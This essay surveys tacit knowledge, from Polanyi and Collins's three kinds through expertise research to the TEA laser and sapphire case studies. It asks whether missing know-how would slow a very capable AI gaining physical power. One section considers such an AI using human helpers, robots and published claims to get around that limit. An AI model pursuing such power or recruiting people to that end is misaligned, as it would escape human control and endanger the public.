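# Tacit knowledge and uncodified know-how as a limit on what AI can do in the physical world

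## What tacit knowledge is and why it might limit AI

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody can. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, and who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognizing a face. Almost anyone can pick out a friend in a crowd of thousands without being able to say how, and a description such as brown hair and a longish nose would fit many other people there. Police in Polanyi's day did get likenesses from witnesses with the Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines to choose from. But the kit works only because the witness can already match each drawing against the remembered face, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), and the witness cannot explain the matching.

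Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in text, drawings, formulas or data so that others can copy it without the author's help. Recipes, patents and circuit diagrams are examples. Polanyi did not think codified and tacit knowledge were sharply separate, because a formula is useless until someone understands and applies it, and that understanding is largely tacit.

The distinction matters for AI because large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from records, mostly text. If much of the know-how needed to run a chemical plant or start up a chip factory was never recorded, a system could master everything ever written and still be bad at making things. Some people conclude that even a very intelligent AI would be slow to gain power in the physical world. Others expect it to pick up the missing know-how from video, robots or human helpers, perhaps quickly.

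### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying in the early 1970s how scientists learn techniques from one another, thinks the term "tacit knowledge" covers too much. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he defined it as things scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. That definition combines two very different conditions, which he later separated in a book. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of that book, he says he will not give up the resulting division into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

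Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, because someone is keeping a secret, a journal has no room for the details, or the expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear. The science blog Nintil gives the example of a published gene-therapy experiment on mice. The paper says that the control animals ate a "normal diet" but does not specify the diet, the anaesthetic, or the temperatures and timings for a standard measurement of DNA. The researchers could supply all of this in an email. Passing on relational knowledge therefore takes someone willing to share it and a learner who knows what to ask. Knowing what to ask is often harder, because a new and difficult experiment has indefinitely many variables that might matter, and the two parties may be watching different ones. Collins found that a laboratory visit often solves the problem, since each side then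 sees the other work.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Reading about it is not enough to learn it, which takes practice and roughly the right sort of body. Collins still thinks scientists could in principle spell the skill out. His example is cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple slowly enough for the rider to stay up by following written rules. On Earth, human bodies and brains are too slow to do this, but a machine with faster reactions would not share that particular limit.

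Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book explains that balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding in traffic draws on a shared sense of how drivers and pedestrians behave. It gives language as another example. On Collins's view, individuals feed on this knowledge like parasites, an image that Taber (2013) discusses in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. People acquire it by living among those who have it, and nobody has found another way. Collins says that no one can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present science will not be enough, though he allows that a genius might explain the social tomorrow.

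The three kinds usually occur together. Engineers can mechanise much of what Collins's master baker does, but judging how far a loaf can stray from the ideal and still be a good loaf takes collective knowledge. Scientific work also combines them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans classify handling equipment as somatic knowledge and judging which other scientists are skilled and trustworthy as collective knowledge. That judgement matters most in new research, where results conflict and scientists can only assess them by the competence of the experimenters.

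Historical cases are hard to interpret as evidence because the three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to someone who lacks them. Acquiring them also looks the same, since it involves spending time with someone who knows. Collins admits that his earlier writings, including the study of laser builders that made the subject famous among sociologists, did not distinguish the three, and that much of what those builders lacked was relational. A failure to copy something from documents therefore shows that the documents were incomplete, but does not by itself show that a better document was impossible.

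Some of the knowledge in factories does not fit neatly into this scheme. *Nintil* claims that no one at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, knows how the company works, including its chief executive. Each employee knows a part, and the company depends on how those parts fit together. An apprentice could not learn all of this from any one person, though it need not be mysterious.

### The objection that nobody bothered to write it down

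Economists have been suspicious of the idea of tacit knowledge. The objection associated with *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) is about cost. Writing know-how down takes time and money, so a firm about to open ten identical plants has far more reason to pay for a manual than a workshop where the apprentice stands next to the master. On this view, most "tacit" knowledge could have been recorded, but recording it wasn't worth the cost. Much of it should therefore get recorded if cameras, sensors and automatic transcription make that cheap, or if somebody badly wants the record.

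Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall replied in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002). They argue that the economists confuse knowledge about the world (know-what) with skill and competence (know-how), and that a whole body of knowledge can rarely be written down without losing some of its original character. They also dispute what they see as the paper's assumption that codification is always progress. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, uses John Searle's philosophy of mind to criticize the division between tacit and codified knowledge itself.

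Another reply is that a message needs a reader who already has a codebook, a stock of knowledge that gives the message's terms meaning. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* credits Duguid (2005) with the point that anyone who tries to put the instructions for use into the message must either make the message wholly self-contained or rely on a codebook somewhere else. That codebook is also a message that someone has to be able to read.

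The economists seem right about relational knowledge, which is close to what they describe. Their objection is weaker for somatic skill, because a human learner given a perfect description of how to balance would still need practice. A model trained on most of the technical literature has a much larger codebook than any apprentice, so it may get more out of the same terse methods section. But it can't recover what the section leaves out unless it can infer it from something else.

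### The argument about AI

Stated as premises, the case for thinking that know-how would hold back even a very capable AI goes like this.

1. Physical power, meaning the ability to make, run or destroy things at scale, takes know-how.
2. Much of that know-how is absent from text.
3. Acquiring it takes slow contact with the world: trying things and seeing what happens, or working beside people who can already do them.
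4. So intelligence alone gives physical power slowly.

The word "alone" in the last line matters because an AI with skilled employees or obedient customers can use their physical labor and much of their know-how. The argument then applies only to what these helpers also lack.

Premise 1 is true of power in general but less obviously true of any particular user. Collins notes that difficult procedures often end up as "turnkey" equipment, with the skill built in, so the buyer needs little of it. A machine may also reach the same result by another method, as when a factory makes bread without copying a baker's wrist movements.

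Premise 2 covers only text, which is just part of what people record. *Nintil* gives the example of a cook who can tell when a quiche is done but cannot say how. Someone who watches footage of many quiches can still get a fair sense of when one is done. Recordings can convey what an expert cannot put into words when the skill has visible signs. But a video of a person meditating teaches almost nothing, and footage helps little with things that people judge by feel or smell. A related puzzle in robotics is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people do without effort is often the hardest to build into a machine.

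Most of the disagreement is about the word "slow" in premise 3. Some lessons take seconds to learn, such as whether a gripper has dropped the cup, and a thousand robots could learn them at once. Others take as long as a cell culture takes to grow. A separate dispute is whether a much faster learner needs fewer rounds of trial and error or only thinks faster between them.

People draw three different conclusions from this material and do not always say which one they mean. The first is that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier, because an AI can never acquire some of the necessary know-how, however long it tries. The second is that it causes a delay of years or decades, because the AI can acquire the know-how only at the pace of experiments, apprenticeships and construction. The third is that it is a minor obstacle, which the AI can overcome in weeks or months or mostly get around. The four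 numbered steps support the second conclusion, but they do not establish how long the delay would be, and a short enough delay would be a minor obstacle.

The barrier is lasting only if some of the missing know-how can never be acquired by a machine and physical power depends on that know-how. The philosopher Barry Smith comes close to arguing this in *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024), though his target is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can, rather than physical power. He argues that tasks like settling a dispute or commanding a special forces squadron would require a machine to predict complex systems. In his view, such systems have no regular statistical distribution, so no body of data represents their future behaviour, and a model that learns from data must fail. He adds that AI will also fail at the tacit side of science, as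 Polanyi described it.

Even if Smith is right about complex systems, the barrier would apply to people, organisms and accidents, and leave much ordinary engineering unaffected. He lists a car, a phone and the Chernobyl power station in its regular state as systems that are not complex, and making and running such things is a large part of physical power. Smith could fairly answer that the firm that builds the phone is a complex system even if the phone is not. But human managers run their firms without being able to predict them, so he would need to explain why a machine could not do the same.

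Collins describes four ways that hard procedures become routine, and his account suggests that tacit knowledge would delay AI. Contact between people brings out what was secret or overlooked. Better science reveals what experts were doing without noticing, so they can then write it down. Skills spread through a community while remaining as tacit as before. Engineers build the procedure into equipment. All four take time, and the third is of doubtful use to an AI that doesn't belong to the community. But over time they make any given procedure depend less and less on personal contact. Scientists keep devising experiments that nobody fully understands yet, so tacit knowledge never runs out, and an AI that only had to reproduce last decade's technology would face a smaller problem than one working at the frontier.

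### Whether a machine can hold tacit knowledge

Critics have long argued that AI cannot reproduce tacit knowledge. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and for decades the best-known critic of AI, argued that experts do not work by following rules, so a rule-based program would not reproduce their skill. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum places a book by Collins arguing against human-level AI in the same tradition of criticism from outside the field.

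Collins grants that animals and machines can do things. He says only that we should not speak of them as having knowledge, because they do not share our social and intentional life. That concession is most of what matters for what AI can do in the physical world. If a robot welds a sound seam, the seam is sound whether or not we say the robot has knowledge.

His claim about collective knowledge is the one that matters in practice. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks have brought startling improvements in handling language and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but he argues that this is not socialisation. A language model has not been brought up among people, which he thinks explains why it produces fabrications as fluently as facts. If he is right, AI should have trouble wherever success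 depends on a community's unspoken standards, such as deciding which laboratory to believe, and less trouble where success can be tested physically, such as whether a bridge stays up.

Dreyfus's argument, for its part, hits programs whose authors wrote the rules. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network. Engineers adjust its internal numbers, the weights, over many examples until the outputs come out right, and usually no one can then say what rule the weights embody. Polanyi's own illustration has gone this way. Chuma and colleagues describe a webcam system that identifies up to thirty faces at once, using a numerical representation of each face whose dimensions no one can interpret. (Two of the four authors work for the company that sells it, but the description would fit face recognition generally.)

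Polanyi and Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, disagreed about whether discovery requires tacit knowledge. Polanyi held that even seeing a good problem takes a tacit foreknowledge of its solution. Simon answered in 1976 that discovery needs only a generator that produces candidates, a test that recognises a solution, and rules of thumb, which people can state, to guide the search. Systems from the Go-playing program AlphaGo to the theorem-prover AlphaProof follow this scheme, with a learned network proposing candidates and an exact checker accepting or rejecting them. They show that the scheme works, but what guides their search is stored in the network's weights, and no one can state it as Simon expected. The scheme works best where the test is quick and exact. For most physical know-how the test is an experiment, so premise 3 applies again.

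In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a network learns beyond what anyone can put into words. They set 42 prediction tasks using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. One kind of model could use only checks that a computer program can run, and a second could also use written criteria. A third was also trained directly on the texts and judgements, and it predicted the judgements best in every field. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap between written criteria and direct training tended to widen as more people took part in the judging, which fits Collins's idea of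 collective knowledge. The researchers do not call this gap tacit knowledge, which is sensible because they can only rule out rival explanations. Because the data are all texts, the result shows that networks can absorb unstated standards from examples, but not whether they can learn manual skills.

Does any of this amount to *knowledge*? Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990. Davies wanted something between a rule that a system explicitly stores and a rule that its behaviour merely happens to fit. He asked for three things:

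- The inputs and outputs must mean something.
- Inputs that share a meaning must run through a common internal cause. A network with one mechanism behind every sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location would qualify, and one that had memorised each sentence separately would not.
- Those inputs must share some property that sends them to the common cause.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition, because the internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that the patterns need only be similar, not identical. In a modern language model, inputs with similar meanings get patterns that lie close together in a mathematical space, which she considers enough to meet the condition.

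Budding's evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered the weights in one place so that the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases they had not edited and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the model's answers about the tower's location had a common cause rather than coming from separately memorised sentences. Budding notes that the change did not always carry over and sometimes affected unrelated facts. She also notes that a later team found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method had really located the fact. She sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word for such a state.

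Davies's tacit knowledge differs from Polanyi's, however, and the shared name is likely to mislead. The location of the Eiffel Tower is highly codified knowledge. If Budding is right, a network can hold such a written fact in a form that nobody wrote, which answers the claim that networks only imitate the surface of text. But a network can learn a welder's feel for the seam only from data that contain some trace of it, and GPT-J was trained only on text.

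## Why human skill takes years to acquire

People acquire know-how slowly, which is one reason to expect machines to acquire it slowly too. Psychologists have studied why since the 1890s, often in fields such as chess and music, where performance is easy to compare. Their findings matter for AI only to the extent that what slows people down would also slow a machine.

### What changes in an expert

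Chess supplied the best-known explanation. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters examine no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but that the moves they examine are better ones. He also found that a master who had seen a position for five seconds could put nearly all the pieces back from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. (Simon is the same Herbert Simon who disagreed with Polanyi about discovery.)

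Chase and Simon showed a chess master, an amateur and a beginner a position for five seconds, then had each rebuild it on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore had a better memory only for the kinds of arrangements that occur in real games.

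Chase and Simon filmed the chess players to find out what the master was remembering, and timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually related. They defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour. Pieces on either side of a longer pause were related little more often than chance would predict. Chase and Simon called each group of pieces placed in quick succession a chunk. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. They proposed that the master has an ordinary short-term memory, but that each place in it holds a label for a whole chunk.

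The account did not fit all their results. They had expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger, but the master also recalled more chunks. They also tested only one master. A later analysis by Fernand Gobet and Simon, which pooled many experiments, found that experts do keep a slight advantage on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes this to the small familiar groupings that turn up even in a random arrangement. If that is right, the correction supports the chunk account.

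Other experts seem to work in a similar way. The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of fire crews, who have to decide quickly what to do in a burning building. He expected them to compare two options, but they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's view that this sort of intuition is simply recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that contains the answer. That would explain why experts are so bad at saying how they know, since the answer comes to mind without the cues that produced it.

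### How quickly practice works

People get faster at a task as they repeat it, but each repetition helps less than the one before. The traditional formula is the power law of practice:

T = aN^(-b)

Here T is the time the task takes on attempt number N, a is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the person improves. If b is 0.3, ten times the practice halves the time, because 10^(-0.3) is about 0.5. A task that takes 100 seconds at first takes 50 on the tenth attempt, 25 on the hundredth and about 12.5 on the thousandth. The first halving costs nine further attempts and the third costs 900. (Economists fit the same kind of curve to the costs of whole factories.)

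Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that the power law comes from averaging people together and that individuals follow an exponential curve instead. On an exponential curve, a person closes the same fraction of the remaining gap with every attempt. Suppose two people both start 100 seconds slower than their eventual best, and one halves this gap every ten attempts while the other needs a hundred. Over the first ten attempts, their average gap shrinks by 28%. Between attempts 100 and 110 it shrinks by only 7%, because almost all of the remaining gap belongs to the slow learner. The average therefore improves by a smaller fraction over time, even though each person keeps closing their own gap at a constant rate.

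In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) considered the further possibility that improvement sometimes starts slowly and then speeds up. An exponential curve with this initial delay fitted best in most of the kinds of task they compared.

If learning follows a power law, people keep improving indefinitely, but each further gain of the same size takes more attempts. If it follows an exponential, they get close to their best and level off, so someone who is still improving at a job after ten years is probably adding new abilities or changing methods. In both cases N is the number of attempts rather than years, so a learner who could make a year's worth of attempts in a day would make a year's progress that day, provided the results came back as quickly.

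### Practice, experience and talent

Long experience in a job does not by itself bring people to the highest level they can reach. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) describes typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved their output by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks once their employer paid a bonus for it. In the paper's account, performance improves through deliberate practice, meaning effortful activities designed to improve a person's current level of performance.

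The researchers asked student violinists and pianists how much they had practised alone over their lives, and the results made the paper famous. The most accomplished reported around 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished groups. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice accounts for most of what people take to be talent. They also endorsed a rule of thumb that reaching international level takes at least ten years. Chess players who learned the rules after the age of 11 took 11.7 years on average to become international masters, and those who started younger took 16.5. The few exceptions they knew of, including Bobby Fischer, took about nine years.

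Later work weakened the claim about talent. A meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues (2014) found that deliberate practice explained much less of the difference between people than Ericsson had supposed. Ericsson and Kyle Harwell defended the original position in a reply that Progress Focused's *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020) summarises. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as deliberate practice, for example whether a teacher has to design it. Chess is a problem for Ericsson's position whichever definition one uses, because some players need several times as many hours as others to reach master level.

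But the two sides are arguing about why some people end up better than others, not why everyone takes so long. Practice could explain little of the difference between two violinists even if both needed it. Even the quickest chess masters need thousands of hours. Still, some people reach the same level with far less practice than others, so chess itself doesn't require a fixed number of hours, and it would be odd if the fastest humans marked the limit for any possible learner.

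### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, to avoid feeding males that will never lay. A professional sexer squeezes the chick open at the vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and decides which sex it is. Good sexers sort around 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. Many say they just see the answer. Philosophers have taken an interest in them because they seem to know something without being able to give reasons for it.

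Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Biederman had looked at published photographs of the bump on and off for almost twenty years without working out how males and females differed. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

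They put this on a single sheet, which took about a minute to read, and tested it on people who had never sexed a chick. These novices sorted 18 photographs with 60.5% accuracy before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. A second group who sorted the pictures twice without the sheet got slightly worse. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. The novices' answers also became more like the professionals', with the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

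The novices did not become professionals in a minute, however. The test used photographs, mostly of rare and difficult types, whereas a sexer with a live chick can vary the pressure to make the shape clearer. The researchers did not test handling, and thought it very unlikely that their novices could match a professional on the job. An accuracy of 84% is also far too low for commercial work. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even, and one who was right 90% of the time would have lost more than two cents a bird.

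The professionals reported reaching 95% accuracy in two to three months on average, but taking between two and six years to reach their best, while sorting about a million birds a year. They spent much of the later period learning extremely rare types, for which the simple rule fails, by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. None of the five could remember seeing a simple diagram or any photographs of the types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare cases would have made this learning much quicker. Nintil similarly proposes a large library of examples with their context for learning expertise in general, but calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

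In Collins's terms, the visual rule was relational, because people could have put it into words but hadn't. The handling is somatic. An interviewer who only asked the sexers how they did it would have concluded that none of the skill could be put into words.

Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that the sexers' skill is not unusual, since people cannot say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. People learn those categories without effort because they notice the right features on their own, but with chicks someone has to direct their attention. Farmers kept poultry for thousands of years before anyone found the difference between male and female chicks, in the 1920s. In 1940 Britain needed people who could tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones, but the enthusiasts who could already do it did not know how they had learned, so the training centres had to develop their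 methods partly by trial and error. Horsey adds that even after learners are told which feature to look for, they need practice before the judgement becomes fast and automatic.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them in detail and drew up a list of signs. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training course.

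### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein's work showed that they are often right. When the two tried to resolve their disagreement, they agreed on two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to have reliable cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through practice with prompt, clear feedback.

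Fire crews and nurses meet both conditions reasonably well. Stock pickers fail the first, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price. Experts who forecast political events years ahead did no better than ordinary newspaper readers in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study. A review by James Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters, and poor performance in clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Several professions appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking what customers owe but poor at spotting fraud.

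Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is right, since a wrong one feels the same.

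Both conditions apply to any learner, including a machine. A machine cannot learn a cue that does not exist, and if it had been trained on data from the doctor's ward, it would have made the same mistake he did. Much practical know-how meets the first condition because metals and chemicals behave regularly, even if the regularities are hard to find. How well the second condition is met varies much more from one job to another.

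### Where the years go

Becoming an expert takes years for several reasons, and people who cite those years as evidence about AI tend not to distinguish between the reasons.

The most obvious reason is the number of examples a learner needs. A chess master is said to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and a chick sexer has to see types that rarely occur. Part of this burden comes from the task, since any learner must see the rare case, hear about it or work it out. But people see cases one at a time, and each new sexer starts from nothing. Many machines can gather examples at once, and engineers can copy what one has learned to the rest. However, neural networks have often needed more examples than people do, whereas a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands. This could matter a great deal when each example is a ruined batch of chemicals, but it hardly matters when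 examples are easy to generate, as in chess, where a program can play itself millions of times.

Of the reasons skill takes years to acquire, slow feedback is the least specific to humans. A chick sexer who is unsure can cut the chick open and know at once. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked, and an engineer may wait years to learn whether a coating lasts. A faster mind would wait just as long for each result, though it might choose better tests, run more of them in parallel and learn more from each one. People also add some delay by keeping poor records or never finding out what happened to a case.

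Limits peculiar to human memory and the human body probably account for a large share of the time. Computer models of memory in Simon's tradition allow about eight seconds to store a new chunk. At that rate a person could store 50,000 chunks in about 110 hours, a small fraction of the thousands that masters put in. The estimate is crude, but if it is roughly right, the remaining hours must go to finding the patterns, forgetting and relearning them, and learning which move each one calls for. People also tire, can concentrate hard for only part of a day, and need many repetitions before their hands do what they intend.

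Experts are also inconsistent. In a study by Lewis Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein cite, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from the results of a personality test. Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, without needing the clinicians to explain their reasoning. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it weighted the same evidence in the same way every time.

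## Copying a laser and a measurement from published papers

Even skilled people can fail to copy one another. The best-known evidence comes from two studies of physicists who tried to reproduce another laboratory's work. These physicists had years of training, so whatever held them up was specific to the new device or measurement.

### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser to Britain from a Canadian defence laboratory he calls Origin. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. The electric discharge that drives such a laser has to pass evenly through the gas, but above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure it usually collapses into an arc. Origin's physicists used pulses too short for an arc to form. They also sent the discharge across the laser rather than along it, which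 kept the voltage manageable. They called the result the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. It first worked in early 1968 and remained secret for two years.

The laser was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler model could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others. Three further searches, including a questionnaire to every university physics department in the country, turned up no others. He interviewed the scientists and toured their laboratories, then did the same at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. A laser either works or doesn't, so he could easily tell who had learned to build one.

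Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people sent from one to work at the other. Nobody had learned to build the laser from an intermediary who had not built one. Collins presents this last point as a general finding in a passage from his 1985 book, quoted in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* (Thornton, 2006). But the evidence for it in the 1974 article is thin, consisting of two attempts that failed when the informant "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

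Contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success either. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

Copying a laser was hard partly because the owners of working lasers did not know why they worked. A physicist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to oppose sudden changes in current, so it matters in a device that runs on very short pulses. Insect Project's *Tacit knowledge* quotes Collins on a similar problem with the wiring. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high,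 for the laser to work. A circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be, but physicists who copied a working laser got a short lead without knowing that they needed one.

Owners also insisted on things that did not matter. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked.

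Builders therefore had to learn what to ignore. Thornton describes how Bob Harrison, a physicist who had already built one TEA laser, made a second while Collins watched. Collins noticed that the new laser had thinner wires, and a graduate student agreed that this might stop it working. Harrison rightly ignored the difference. Collins thought that without Harrison's judgement they might have spent months checking such differences. No set of instructions could list every detail that doesn't matter, though an expert could have answered the question about the wires in a sentence.

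### The ringing of sapphire

The second case concerns a measurement. A sapphire crystal rings for a long time when struck, and physicists express this as its quality factor, or Q. It is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The time the vibration takes to fall to half its size is

t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

where f is the number of vibrations per second, here about 40,000. For about twenty years a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million at room temperature, which corresponds to a halving time of about 37 minutes. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, or under five minutes. Physicists cared about the difference because they wanted to build gravitational-wave detectors, whose mirrors need a very high Q to keep noise down.

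To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. Most of the skill lies in preventing these leaks. Collins watched physicists at Glasgow University learn how to do it from a Moscow physicist he calls by the pseudonym Checkhov.

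Some of what they learned was simple once they had seen it. Checkhov hung the crystal from fine Chinese silk, whereas the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He kept the thread very short, which made it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours the Glasgow group had been spending on pumping before each measurement and let them make more attempts.

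Greasing the thread was harder. The thread needs a thin film of fat where it touches the crystal. Too little makes the thread stick and slip, and too much makes the crystal wobble. In one of Checkhov's methods, the experimenter rubs lard into a thicker thread, wipes most of it off, and briefly hangs the crystal in it to leave a faint ring of grease. The experimenter then rehangs the crystal with the fine thread sitting in that ring. In the other method, Checkhov drew the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used. When one run gave a slightly low result, an experimenter blamed too little grease, which he could tell from the look of the band.

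None of this was secret. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book, published in English in 1985, that a fatty film between the thread and the crystal was important, and had suggested pork fat. The book also showed a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic. The Glasgow group was already using a commercial grease, but they didn't know how much to use, how to apply it, or how much trouble to take over it.

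### Knowing that it can be done

The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they learned from Checkhov was patience. They used to work for a morning, get the same Q several times, and take that as the answer. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed such a result.

But that patience only makes sense if a better result exists. Someone who fails to copy a result can't tell whether they are doing it badly or the original claim was wrong. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser takes so long to line up that nobody would believe it could work unless someone had told them. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said.

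Suppose a competent newcomer has a one in twenty chance of success on each attempt if the published claim is true, and no chance if it is false. A physicist who starts out 50% sure of the claim and fails twenty times should then be about 26% sure. One who starts out 99% sure should still be about 97% sure after twenty failures. The same results therefore give the first physicist good reason to stop and the second good reason to carry on.

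The Glasgow group were in the second position because they had met the Russians. They spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the care they saw and Checkhov's ability to predict what each adjustment would do convinced the group that the Russian results were right. He left them a crystal, and in three weeks they tried 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. Anyone who distrusted him would have thought this was an excuse, but the group believed him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford University with no Russian present.

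Knowledge that something is possible can be very easy to pass on. Most British physicists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*, and within eighteen months seven laboratories had built one or were trying to. The physicists at Origin had had to persist despite being told that the principle could not work. With sapphire, though, the published claim was not enough, because some Western physicists doubted the Russian results or suspected that the Russians had special crystals. An AI can use the many claims in the literature to avoid searching blindly, but it would still have to decide which ones are worth pursuing after twenty failed attempts.

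### How far the evidence goes

Neither case shows that documents cannot transmit this sort of know-how. The samples are small, and Collins chose the laser because it suited his argument. He acknowledges that the field was untypical because it was new and experimental. The twenty years in the sapphire case also make the difficulty look greater than it was. Collins attributes only some of the delay to missing know-how, and the Cold War had kept the two sides apart. After going to Moscow, the Glasgow group succeeded within about a year, which included three weeks of working alongside the Russians.

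The laser papers were also poor instructions, partly on purpose. Scientists wrote the early ones to establish who had been first. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it but never enough for others to do it. Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which one described as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". They were mostly worried that competitors would get ahead of them.

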